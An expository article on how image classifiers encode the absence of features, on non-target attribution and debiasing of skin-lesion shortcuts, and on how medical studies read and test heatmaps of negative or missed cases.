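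The "no lesion" logit of the four-region classifier, 5 − 10·max(x1, x2, x3, x4), meets this definition. Adding a lesion with evidence of 0.9 to region 3 of the negative image (0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) would lower the logit from 3 to −4, so it encodes the absence of a lesion.

This logit also has the two parts that Hesse and colleagues use to prove that networks can contain such neurons: a negative weight on whatever detects the concept, here −10, and a source of positive input, here the bias of +5. Inside a network, the positive input matters because a ReLU usually follows each neuron. Suppose a neuron's only input is a snout detector with a weight of −1. Its activation is 0 without a snout and −1 with one, and the ReLU turns both into 0. Adding a constant 1 changes the values to 1 and 0, so later layers can distinguish the two cases.

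The positive input can also come from an average over the previous layer or from a second concept. If it comes from a second concept, the neuron responds to that concept when the first is absent.

Researchers had already found individual examples in InceptionV1, a network for classifying photographs. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector for black-and-white areas in which almost all the large weights are negative and connect to color detectors. It is active where none of those colors appears. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons for left-facing and right-facing dog heads that inhibit each other. Hesse and colleagues wanted to know how common such neurons are and how to find them without tracing the weights by hand.

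### Explaining a class on images of other classes

Software usually computes a heatmap for a class on an image of that class. If the network relies on the absence of a snout to recognize the class, the image has no snout pixels that could receive negative values, so the heatmap can show only the positive input.

The first remedy is non-target attribution, which computes the attribution for one class on images of other classes. Some of those images will contain the missing concept. Because the concept lowers the class's score, its pixels get negative values.

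We can try this with Integrated Gradients, using the clean image as the reference. For the "no lesion" logit, the negative image gets (−2, 0, 0, 0) and the positive image gets (−9, 0, 0, 0). The second map, the non-target attribution, shows how strongly a lesion counts against "no lesion", but it is also the positive image's ordinary lesion heatmap with the sign reversed. The remedy therefore adds no information for a classifier with a single output.

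A map for "no tumor" could add information if that class has its own logit, as in the four-class brain network. Suppose we compute this map on scans with a glioma. Negative values on the tumor would show that a tumor lowers the "no tumor" logit. Values near zero would suggest that healthy scans get the label "no tumor" because their tumor logits are low. We would still have to compare the maps for all four classes, since the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Hesse and colleagues did not test a tumor detector.

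The second remedy changes feature visualization, which searches for an image that activates a neuron as strongly as possible. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) notes that nearly every tool for studying features relies on such images. For a neuron that encodes an absence, the search avoids the very concept we want to find. Hesse and colleagues therefore search for the input that minimizes the activation:

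x̂ = argmin_x z_j(x)

Here z_j is the activation before the ReLU, since the ReLU would erase all differences between negative values. *Feature Visualization* (2017) had already mentioned using very negative examples to see more of a feature's range. Hesse and colleagues use them to identify what must be absent for a neuron to activate.

### A motion detector and a green pixel

The first experiment uses a model of motion vision in fruit flies. Some of a fly's neurons respond to rightward motion, and leftward motion inhibits them. An approaching predator produces motion in several directions at once, so the inhibition helps the fly distinguish the predator from something moving steadily to the right.

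The researchers built a small network with the same structure and set its weights by hand. Its first layer measures left-to-right motion, L, and right-to-left motion, R. The first output is L − R and the second is (L + R)/2. If each motion present has a strength of 1, a sequence with only left-to-right motion gives outputs of 1 and 0.5, and a sequence with both motions gives 0 and 1.

For the first output, the standard Integrated Gradients map marked only the left-to-right motion, and the most activating patch showed only that motion. Neither revealed that right-to-left motion has to be absent. On the sequence with both motions, the non-target map gave the right-to-left motion negative values. The least activating patch also showed right-to-left motion. The second output had no negative weights, and its lowest activation was 0, which correctly indicated that nothing inhibits it.

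The second experiment tested whether a network would learn an encoded absence during training. Each image had 8 to 12 red, blue or purple pixels on a black background, and half of the images also had one green pixel. After training on 20,000 images, a two-layer network without biases could tell the two classes apart. The "no green" output had a positive weight on a channel that responded to red and blue, and a negative weight on a channel that responded to green.

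The standard map for "no green" marked only the red and blue pixels. These pixels supplied the positive input, although their number varied over the same range in both classes and so carried no information about whether a green pixel was present. When the researchers computed the "no green" map on an image with a green pixel, that pixel got a negative value. When they added a green pixel to images that lacked one, the average "no green" activation fell from 0.22 to −0.11.

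Heatmaps of healthy scans could therefore mislead readers. If a "no tumor" logit gets its positive input from ordinary brain tissue, a standard map would mark that tissue, and a reader might take it for evidence of health. But diseased scans could contain the same tissue, in which case the logit would be higher for the healthy scan because the tumor is missing.

The small network also learned negative weights on the other colors for its "green" output, although the task didn't require them, so red pixels counted against "green". Training did not always converge, and the researchers reported the best of five runs.

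### Patches that suppress a channel

Hesse and colleagues then examined three networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. VGG19 and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which divides an image into small squares called tokens and relates them to one another.

For each channel in the last layer before classification, the researchers found the 100 photographs that activated it most. They also moved a 48 × 48 pixel window across the validation photographs to find the patches that activated the channel least. They then pasted one of these patches into a random corner of each of the 100 photographs and measured the activation again. As a control, they pasted random patches, which create similar artificial edges.

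| Network | No patch | Least activating patch | Random patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 0.94 | 2.68 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.24 | −0.18 | −0.17 |

The numbers are mean activations for the convolutional networks and the lowest activation over all tokens for the transformer. In VGG19, the least activating patches cut the mean activation by 68%, compared with 10% for random patches. In ResNet-50, the cuts were 83% and 11%. The researchers had selected the patches for the effect they had when shown alone, so the test shows that the effect carries over to other photographs.

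With patches of 64 × 64 pixels, the means fell below zero, to −0.38 in VGG19 and −0.09 in ResNet-50, which is possible only before a ReLU. VGG19 applies a ReLU right after this layer and sets negative values to zero, so part of the measured drop would not reach the next layer. The earlier experiment on labels is a better guide to the effect on predictions. In that experiment, suppression alone changed only a small share of predictions.

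The difference from random patches was statistically significant for all 512 channels in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in the transformer. Hesse and colleagues conclude that encoded absences are a systematic property of image classifiers. This follows from their definition, but the definition sets no minimum drop in activation, and almost any neuron with negative weights will have some pattern that lowers its activation, so the size of the drop is more informative. In ResNet-50, the drop was large in the first and last of four blocks and much smaller in the middle two. In the third block, for example, the least activating patches lowered the mean activation from 0.26 to 0.18, and random patches lowered it to 0.24.

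The researchers also found that one channel that mattered for the class "Border Collie" responded most to patches showing parts of Border Collies and least to patches showing parts of Leonbergers, another breed of dog. They describe the same pattern in other channels and suggest that encoded absences help a network rule out similar classes. Hesse and colleagues compare this to recognizing an Irish setter partly by the lack of features typical of other breeds.

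The evidence for this interpretation is weaker than the evidence for suppression. The paper illustrates it with three channels, and for each one the researchers hand-picked three of the eight least activating patches to make the concept clearer. For two of the channels, the full set of eight patches includes several unrelated concepts.

### Logical formulas for neurons

An earlier paper, *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020), used NOT to describe neurons in a network that classifies scenes. For each neuron, Mu and Andreas marked the places in the images where its activations were in the top 0.5% and compared them with areas that people had labeled, for example, "water" or "blue". Their algorithm combined the labels with AND, OR and NOT and looked for the formula whose area best overlapped the marked places.

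The formula "water OR river" overlapped one neuron's strongest activations with an intersection over union of 0.15. Adding "AND NOT blue" raised this to 0.16, so the activations matched water outside blue areas slightly better than water in general. But the neuron might respond to the texture of murky water, with no effect from blue. The formula describes where the neuron is active, but a neuron encodes the absence of a concept only if adding that concept lowers its activation.

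Hesse and colleagues compared the two ideas by pasting in patches that showed the concepts following NOT in these formulas. In the VGG19 channels that had such a formula, mean activation was 2.53 with random patches and 2.51 with the NOT patches. In ResNet-50, it was 0.15 with both. The NOT concepts therefore inhibited the channels hardly more than random patches did. The formulas could still be right, because Mu and Andreas were trying to describe when a neuron is active. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) improves the search for such formulas but still scores them by overlap.

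### Colored patches beside skin lesions

A network can also learn to use the absence of something medically irrelevant. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) reports that about half of the benign images in the ISIC collection of skin images contain colorful patches, such as band-aids, and that none of the malignant images do. An ordinary network trained on these images learns to treat a patch as a sign that the lesion is benign.

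To correct this, the researchers penalized the network during training whenever the patch contributed to its prediction. The penalty raised the F1 score from 0.56 to 0.60 on the whole test set, and from 0.56 to 0.61 on images without patches. The collection had no malignant lesions with patches, so the researchers could not test how a patch would affect the prediction for a cancer.

Hesse and colleagues created those missing images. They took equal numbers of benign and malignant images from ISIC, 1,168 for training and 524 for validation, and added an artificial colored patch to every benign training image. They then used three methods to train a version of ResNet-50 with separate benign and malignant logits.

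Let P be the area of the patch and A(x, t) the Integrated Gradients attribution for class t on image x. The penalty uses the average size of the attribution inside the patch:

g(t) = |A(x, t)·P| / (|P| + 10^−5)

The small constant prevents division by zero on images without a patch. With BCE as the usual classification error and λ as the strength of the penalty, the three quantities to minimize were:

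- No debiasing: BCE
- Presence debiasing: BCE + 2λ·g(benign)
- Presence and absence debiasing: BCE + λ·[g(benign) + g(malignant)]

Presence debiasing, the ordinary method, stops a patch from raising the benign logit but doesn't limit how far the patch can lower the malignant logit. For example, a patch that raised the benign logit by 4 before debiasing may afterward leave that logit unchanged and lower the malignant logit by 4 instead. The gap between the two logits is the same, so the patch influences the label just as much. The third version prevents this by using a non-target attribution, which explains the malignant logit on benign images.

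The researchers tested all three versions with patches only on benign images, with no patches, and with patches only on malignant images, which inverts the bias. The table shows accuracy averaged over the two classes and five training runs.

| Training | Patches on benign images | No patches | Patches on malignant images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Presence debiasing | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
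| Presence and absence debiasing | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 |

Without debiasing, the network had learned little except to look for the patch. After presence debiasing, an accuracy of 0.77 on images without patches makes the problem seem mostly solved, and only the inverted test shows how much of the shortcut is left. The results for each class make this clearer:

| Training | Benign, with patch | Benign, without | Malignant, without | Malignant, with patch |
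|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Presence debiasing | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.17 |
| Presence and absence debiasing | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.43 |

After presence debiasing, the network recognized 88% of the malignant lesions without a patch but only 17% of those with one. It still used the absence of a patch as a sign of malignancy, so a band-aid beside a melanoma could lead to a false negative. Ordinary heatmaps would have shown little sign of this problem, because the share of attribution inside the patch had fallen from 40% to 8% on images with the training bias.

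The same architecture scored 0.81 when the researchers trained and tested it without patches. Hesse and colleagues conclude from the matching 0.81 in the first table that their method removes the bias. The inverted test doesn't support such a strong conclusion. A network that ignored the patch should do about equally well with and without it, but accuracy on malignant lesions still fell from 88% to 43% when a patch was present. Some of this fall could occur because a bright patch disturbs any network. The researchers don't report how the network trained without patches did on the inverted test, which would have settled the question.

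They also chose λ by its results on unbiased data, which a hospital with only biased images could not do. The extra penalty is useful only if the two classes have separate logits. In a single-output classifier, the benign logit is the negative of the malignant logit, so g(benign) equals g(malignant) and the second and third formulas are identical.

A weaker bias, affecting only half of the training images, was harder to notice. The three versions scored 0.82, 0.83 and 0.83 on images without patches, which would probably not raise concern, but 0.41, 0.46 and 0.64 on the inverted test. Penalizing absence helped less with a vision transformer and the full bias, where the inverted scores were 0.16, 0.56 and 0.60.

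Similar shortcuts appear in networks trained on real skin images. *S²COPE* (2026) reports that inserting a colored patch into malignant ISIC images that a model had classified correctly made it misclassify 74.9% of them. Removing images with such artifacts from the training data and retraining the final classifier lowered this to 59.9%. A shortcut can also be a color rather than an object. *From What to How* (2025) reports that a melanoma classifier treated a red hue as a sign of "not melanoma". Manipulating the red coloration reduced its accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised it on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%.

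Part of the difficulty is that people use masks to describe the shortcut to the training software, and a mask cannot outline the patch that is missing from a malignant image. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) points out that the masks for ISIC mark a patch only where there is one, so they do not specify the whole false correlation. Hesse and colleagues get around this by using the benign images, where the patch is visible, to correct the malignant logit.

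### From a dataset to one patient

Non-target attribution takes more computation than an ordinary heatmap. In the skin experiment, it roughly doubled the computation needed for training. With 1,000 classes, a full analysis would need 1,000 maps for each image. Hesse and colleagues suggest finding a channel's least activating patches first and computing maps only for the photographs those patches came from. In a trial with ten such photographs per channel, the average negative attribution was 178, compared with 112 for random photographs.

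The 112 also shows how noisy the maps are. Random photographs may contain some suppressing features, but Integrated Gradients produces negative values for other reasons too. In the skin experiment, malignant images without a patch already had an average negative attribution of 927, and inserting a patch raised it to 1,469. A negative value is therefore only a reason to test a feature by inserting it and measuring the change in activation. This test is also imperfect, because an inserted patch covers whatever was there before.

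Another limitation is the assumption that each neuron represents one concept. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The patches that activate such a neuron least can be just as mixed. Hesse and colleagues extend their definition to directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. If z(x) is the list of activations in a layer and v is a direction, the activation along v is the inner product ⟨v, z(x)⟩, and v encodes the absence of a concept if the concept lowers this activation. Finding directions that correspond to clear concepts is a separate research problem.

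The main difficulty for a clinician is that these explanations describe the classifier, not the scan. A non-target map of "no tumor" can show that a tumor usually lowers the "no tumor" score. But the map comes from other patients' scans, so it would be the same whether the current patient's negative result is right or wrong.

A non-target map is more useful to an engineer, who can use it to find a classifier's blind spots. For example, the faulty four-region classifier registers 0 for region 4. If it were given an image with a lesion there, the non-target map for "no lesion" would have no negative value in region 4, although the image's true label is "lesion".

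Some networks are designed to use absence as evidence and can report it for a single image. *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences* (2024) describes NP-ProtoPNet, which Singh and Yow introduced in 2021 and tested on chest X-rays for COVID-19. The network compares parts of an image with learned examples from each class, called prototypes. A match with a class's own prototypes counts for that class, and so does the lack of a match with the prototypes of other classes. A clinician could therefore see which signs of disease the network did not find in an X-ray.

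This works only for a network built this way, so it can't explain an existing classifier. The review also warns that the negative scores can outweigh the positive ones. The network may then assign class D mainly because the image looks nothing like A, B or C, even if it looks only slightly like D. If D were "normal", an X-ray with an unfamiliar disease could get that label because it matched none of the diseases the network had learned.

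## How medical studies read and test heatmaps of negative cases

Medical papers on image classifiers often show an ordinary heatmap of a negative case and interpret it in a sentence or two. *Multimodal AI diagnostic system for neuromyelitis optica based on ultrawide-field fundus photography* (Gu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) does this for a network that detects an autoimmune disease of the optic nerve and spinal cord in wide-angle photographs of the retina. In eyes with the disease, the strongest signal was on and around the optic nerve. Eyes without it had no strong signal there, and the researchers interpret the lack of signal as an absence of the disease's characteristic features.

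That interpretation assumes the network responds whenever those features are present. Using photographs alone, the network missed three of the 33 affected test eyes, a sensitivity of 90.9%. The paper shows one map of a positive case and one of a negative case, but none of the missed cases. If the network responded only weakly to the optic nerve in those three eyes, their maps would also lack a strong signal there, and a reader would draw the same conclusion.

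"Negative" here also means only that an eye doesn't have this one disease. Of the 130 comparison eyes in the test set, 14 had glaucoma, which also damages the optic nerve. So the lack of a signal on the nerve isn't evidence that the nerve is healthy.

### Six maps from a stroke detector

In *TrustNet*, Inamdar, Gudigar and colleagues (2026) interpret the heatmaps of a network that detects strokes on brain CT. They chose six images at random and described the maps by outcome. The color covered the damaged tissue in detected strokes and was diffuse or misplaced in missed ones. In correct negatives, it was minimal or marked "nondiagnostic regions", which they take as support for the network's reliability in ruling out stroke.

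With six images and four possible outcomes, no outcome can have had more than three examples. The descriptions also depend on knowing the right answer, which a clinician may not have yet. A bright spot on healthy tissue is "misplaced" if the patient has had a stroke and "nondiagnostic" if not, although the spot may look the same in both cases.

The researchers also tried to correct errors with a measure of how bright a map is. The mean saliency intensity (MSI) of a map with U × V pixels is

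MSI = (1/UV) Σ_ij C_ij

where C_ij is the value of a pixel after rescaling to between 0 and 1. They found that wrong predictions tended to have a high MSI and correct ones a low or moderate MSI. They set a threshold D at whichever was lower, the highest MSI among the true positives or the highest among the true negatives. If a wrong prediction had an MSI of at least D, they reversed it.

This rule starts from predictions already known to be wrong, but a hospital would not know which predictions those are. If the researchers had applied it to every prediction in the data they used to set the threshold D, it would have reversed at least one true positive and one true negative, because by definition each group has a case that reaches D. The rule also reverses a prediction only when its heatmap is bright, so a missed stroke with a faint heatmap stays "normal".

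In the test that divided the data by patient, the network missed 34 stroke images. A separate uncertainty check ran the network 20 times with small random changes and set aside the least certain predictions, including 20 of the misses. The heatmap rule then corrected none of the remaining 14. In a test that divided the data by image instead, it corrected one of three.

The four-region classifier shows why average brightness is hard to interpret. After rescaling, the Grad-CAM map averages 0 for the clean image, 0.33 for the positive image and 0.63 for the negative image. The negative image has the brightest map on average because no single region stands out. A false negative with the same evidence would have the same average.

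### A sample without normal eyes

*CNN-Based Retinal OCT Classification* (Sherifi, Halili and Kasa-Halili, November 2026) accidentally left negative cases out of its heatmaps. The researchers trained a network to sort cross-sectional scans of the retina into three diseases and "normal", then applied Grad-CAM to four correct and four wrong predictions from the beginning of the test set. Because the test images were ordered by class, all eight scans showed the same disease, an abnormal growth of blood vessels. The researchers acknowledge that these maps can't show how Grad-CAM behaves on normal scans.

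The eight maps don't cover missed disease either. In the four wrong predictions, the network named a different disease, but elsewhere in the test set it labeled 49 diseased scans "normal", about 1% of its 5,008 "normal" predictions. The researchers propose examining the two most common errors next, but in both the network wrongly predicted drusen (small deposits in the retina), so this would still leave out the 49 missed cases.

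A faint or scattered map can lead to several conclusions, which need different assumptions:

| Conclusion | What it assumes | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Little in the scan raised the disease score | All maps use the same color scale | The software rescales each map separately |
| The network found no disease features, and nothing visible counted against the disease | The map includes negative values | A ReLU has removed them |
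| The patient does not have the disease | The network responds to the disease wherever it occurs | The prediction is a false negative |

Clinicians most need to check the last assumption, but they can't confirm it from the map. In a false negative, the network responded too weakly to a real finding, so the map might be weak too. The thyroid ultrasound maps described earlier looked much the same whether the gland was healthy or the detector had missed a nodule.

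### Why the usual tests leave negatives out

Most tests of medical heatmaps compare a map with an expert's outline of the finding. An image without the finding has no outline, so these tests can't score its map.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists on ten findings. Two radiologists outlined each finding, and three others marked the same findings independently to show how closely experts agree. The study used two metrics, intersection over union and the hit rate, which is the share of cases in which the brightest pixel falls inside the outline. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but all seven located findings less accurately than the radiologists did. The gap was largest for findings that were small or had complex shapes.

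The researchers left out the label "No Finding" because localization doesn't apply to it, and they calculated their main scores only on X-rays where the finding was present. They included the other X-rays in a further overlap analysis, but blanked the map whenever the model's probability was below a chosen level. A finding that was present therefore scored 0 if the model's probability was below that level, whatever the original map showed. They saw little value in extending the hit rate to X-rays without the finding, because every map has a brightest pixel regardless of what the model predicts.

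Saporta and colleagues list this among the limits of their work. They point out that radiologists also use the absence of features. A lack of normal lung texture near the chest wall suggests a collapsed lung, and the lack of an effusion pattern helps rule out fluid around the lungs. They propose that future work explore counterfactual explanations for such cases.

Later benchmarks are larger, but many still need an outline of the finding. *XBench* (2025) evaluates seven models that link images with text, on 36 findings and 12,601 cases. It again measures localization by overlap and by whether the map points to the right place.

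### Comparing missed findings with correct negatives

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether a map can reveal that a prediction is wrong. This requires a correct label for each X-ray but no outline, so they could include predictions of absence. For each map they computed the anatomical enrichment:

E = (share of the attribution inside the chest region) / (share of the image that the chest region covers)

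An evenly spread map has E = 1, and the researchers gave blank maps the same value. They compared E for missed findings and correct negatives, and the table shows the results for their convolutional network with Grad-CAM. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen missed finding has a higher E than a randomly chosen correct negative. A value of 50% would mean that E does not help tell the two groups apart.

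| X-rays from | Predictions of absence | Missed findings | Chance of a higher E for the missed finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 120,640 | 4,092 | 65% |
| Stanford | 5,280 | 595 | 70% |
| Hanoi | 34,828 | 985 | 78% |

The maps of missed findings therefore differed on average from those of correct negatives. Chapagai and colleagues describe this as a sign of near misses, where the network detected fairly strong evidence in the chest but not enough to reach the threshold. Part of the difference might also come from blank maps, if they were more common among correct negatives.

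A clinician can recognize a near miss more easily from the score. The distance between the score and the threshold separated missed findings from correct negatives with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.84. The researchers combined this distance with a second measure of confidence and tuned the combination at the training hospital. Adding E then raised the AUROC by at most 0.002 for the convolutional network and 0.008 for a vision transformer.

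Retuning the combination with labeled X-rays from each new hospital gave gains of up to 0.052. But the weight on E varied between hospitals, so a rule learned at one hospital would not have worked as well at another. E also cannot help with a finding that produces no response in the network, because there is then no evidence to concentrate in the chest.

### The VinDr-CXR audit

*Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?* (Zain, Mahamud and colleagues, 2026) examines the maps of missed findings in more detail. The audit is for hospital teams and outside reviewers who inspect heatmaps before a classifier goes into use and may take a plausible map as a sign that the prediction is right.

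The audit used 15,000 chest X-rays from VinDr-CXR, a public Vietnamese collection in which several radiologists independently drew boxes around 14 kinds of finding. The researchers kept the boxes on which at least two of three radiologists agreed. They made 1,528 Integrated Gradients maps for DenseNet-121, ConvNeXtV2-Tiny and the transformer Swin-B, and measured how well the attributions matched the boxes. Even when the predictions were correct, the share of the attribution inside the boxes was at most 0.153.

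That share is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the boxes, since a box covering 15% of an image would receive 15% of an evenly spread map. Zain and colleagues therefore compared the maps for false positives with an analytic null, a value calculated for maps unrelated to the boxes. In these cases, the network had named the wrong finding on an X-ray with a real abnormality. Across the three networks, the attribution inside the boxes was 9.8% above the null (p = 7.4 × 10^−16). The maps looked convincing despite the wrong label because they marked a real abnormality.

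The audit calls a false negative "attentive" if the map covers the missed finding and "blind" if it does not. For Swin-B, 51.4% of the misses were attentive, including every missed case of an enlarged heart. In the four-region example, missing a lesion in region 1 that the classifier registers as 0.2 would be an attentive miss, while missing one in region 4 would be a blind miss if the classifier always registers 0 there.

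The distinction is useful to an engineer. An attentive miss may need only a lower threshold, while a blind one suggests that the network hasn't learned to recognize the finding or doesn't use part of the image. A clinician can't make the distinction for a new patient, because it requires a box around the missed finding. Without the box, the clinician can't tell the bright area on an attentive miss from a harmless one on a healthy X-ray.

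The figure of 51.4% also needs caution because an enlarged heart fills so much of the chest that even a map unrelated to the disease would often cover it. The null comparison concerned false positives. A similar check for false negatives would place the boxes of missed findings on the maps of healthy X-rays. If about half of those maps also covered the boxes, the attentive misses would not show that the network had responded to the findings.

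Each map also explained the class with the highest score. When the network missed a finding, that class may have been a different disease. If so, a map that highlighted the area of the missed finding would mean that the network had used that area as evidence for the other disease. This choice of class also excluded three important findings from the audit, including pneumothorax.

Zain and colleagues also replaced the trained weights with random ones and checked whether the maps changed. If a map shows what the network has learned, the old and new maps should have little in common. Their correlation was −0.164 for Swin-B and 0.263 for ConvNeXtV2-Tiny, but 0.512 for DenseNet-121, which narrowly failed the test. A map that changes little may mostly follow the edges in the X-ray, which can look much the same in healthy and diseased chests. Chapagai and colleagues ran a similar test of Grad-CAM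 on their own DenseNet-121 and found a correlation of only 0.03, so maps from this type of network don't always fail.

Zain and colleagues conclude that overlap between a map and a box is not evidence that a diagnosis is correct. They offer the audit as a source of warnings alongside ordinary error analysis. The audit's measures can't score a true negative because they compare maps with boxes, so the audit doesn't show how the maps of missed findings differ from those of healthy chests.

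### A breast MRI model that scores its own map

The networks in these studies compute a score first, and a separate method then produces the map. Oviedo, Kazerouni and colleagues (2025), in *Cancer Detection in Breast MRI Screening via Explainable AI Anomaly Detection*, reverse this order. Their model is an anomaly detector, which learns what normal breasts look like and gives high scores to anything that departs from that. Their study included 9,738 MRI exams. Allegretto, in *Explainable AI model finds breast tumors on MRI*, describes how the model works:

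1. The input is a flat image of the breast that keeps the brightest value along each line through the three-dimensional scan.
2. The network computes an anomaly score for each part of this image. Together, these scores are the heatmap.
3. The model averages the scores over all the pixels and uses the average to classify the exam as malignant or not.

If the anomaly scores in the four-region example are the evidence values, their averages are 0 for the clean image, 0.125 for the negative image and 0.3 for the positive image. A blank map always averages 0, so it can't accompany a high score.

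The guarantee comes from the model's design. Post-hoc methods generally can't provide it for an existing classifier, because the classifier's score doesn't depend on the map. Some ordinary networks come close, because their raw Grad-CAM map sums to the logit minus the bias, but this no longer holds after the usual ReLU and rescaling. Rescaling each of the breast MRI model's anomaly maps separately would also mislead readers, because a nearly blank map could become bright.

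Averaging the scores of an image's regions can hide a small lesion. Suppose an image has 100 regions, 99 that score 0.1 and one with a lesion that scores 0.9. The average is 0.108, which is lower than the average for a healthy image that scores 0.12 everywhere. The model could therefore classify the image with the lesion as normal, but a radiologist could still find the lesion as a bright spot on the heatmap.

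A blank map means the model's score can't be high, but the patient may still have cancer. Allegretto reports results for exams of which 1.85% were malignant, with the threshold set low enough to detect 97% of the cancers. The model correctly classified 13% of the cancer-free exams as negative, compared with 9% for a standard classifier. In 10,000 such exams, about 1,280 would get a negative result, including five or six with cancer. The risk of cancer after a negative result would therefore be about 0.4%, compared with 1.85% across all exams.

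The researchers also compared the location of the anomalies with expert annotations. The area under the curve was 0.92, against 0.81 for the standard classifier. This comparison again requires a tumor to annotate.

### What radiologists do when nothing is marked

A limited search found no reader study that separately reports how clinicians use heatmaps when a classifier's output is negative. The closest evidence comes from a study that used boxes instead of heatmaps. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2025) showed three radiologists 180 chest X-rays, 120 of them with a nodule or mass. The researchers told the radiologists that the boxes came from an AI system with 80% sensitivity and specificity, but had chosen the boxes themselves to produce these rates.

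Sixty of the X-rays had no box. Of these, 48 had no nodule or mass, and the other 12 had one that the simulated AI system had missed. To a radiologist, an X-ray without a box is similar to one with a blank heatmap. Each radiologist read all the X-rays with the AI system, then again without it at least two weeks later. The table shows how many they read correctly.

| Radiologist | 48 without a nodule: with AI | Without AI | 12 missed nodules: with AI | Without AI |
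|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 45 | 8 | 7 |
| 2 | 47 | 31 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 42 | 46 | 7 | 5 |

Radiologist 2 seems to have taken the lack of a box as a sign that the lungs were clear. This radiologist was nearly always right when there was no nodule, but failed to detect 10 of the 12 nodules that the AI system missed. The other two radiologists did slightly better on the missed nodules with the AI system, but they also raised more false alarms. Together, the three found 17 of 36 missed nodules with the AI system and 20 of 36 without it, so most of the effect on Radiologist 2 is not visible in the total.

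Twelve cases are too few to establish how radiologists generally respond. All three radiologists also used the AI system in the first session, so practice may have affected the comparison. The main eye-tracking analysis covered only the X-rays with a correct box, so it doesn't show whether the radiologists searched less carefully when there was none. Heatmaps could affect readers differently from boxes, because even on a negative scan a heatmap usually contains some color to interpret.
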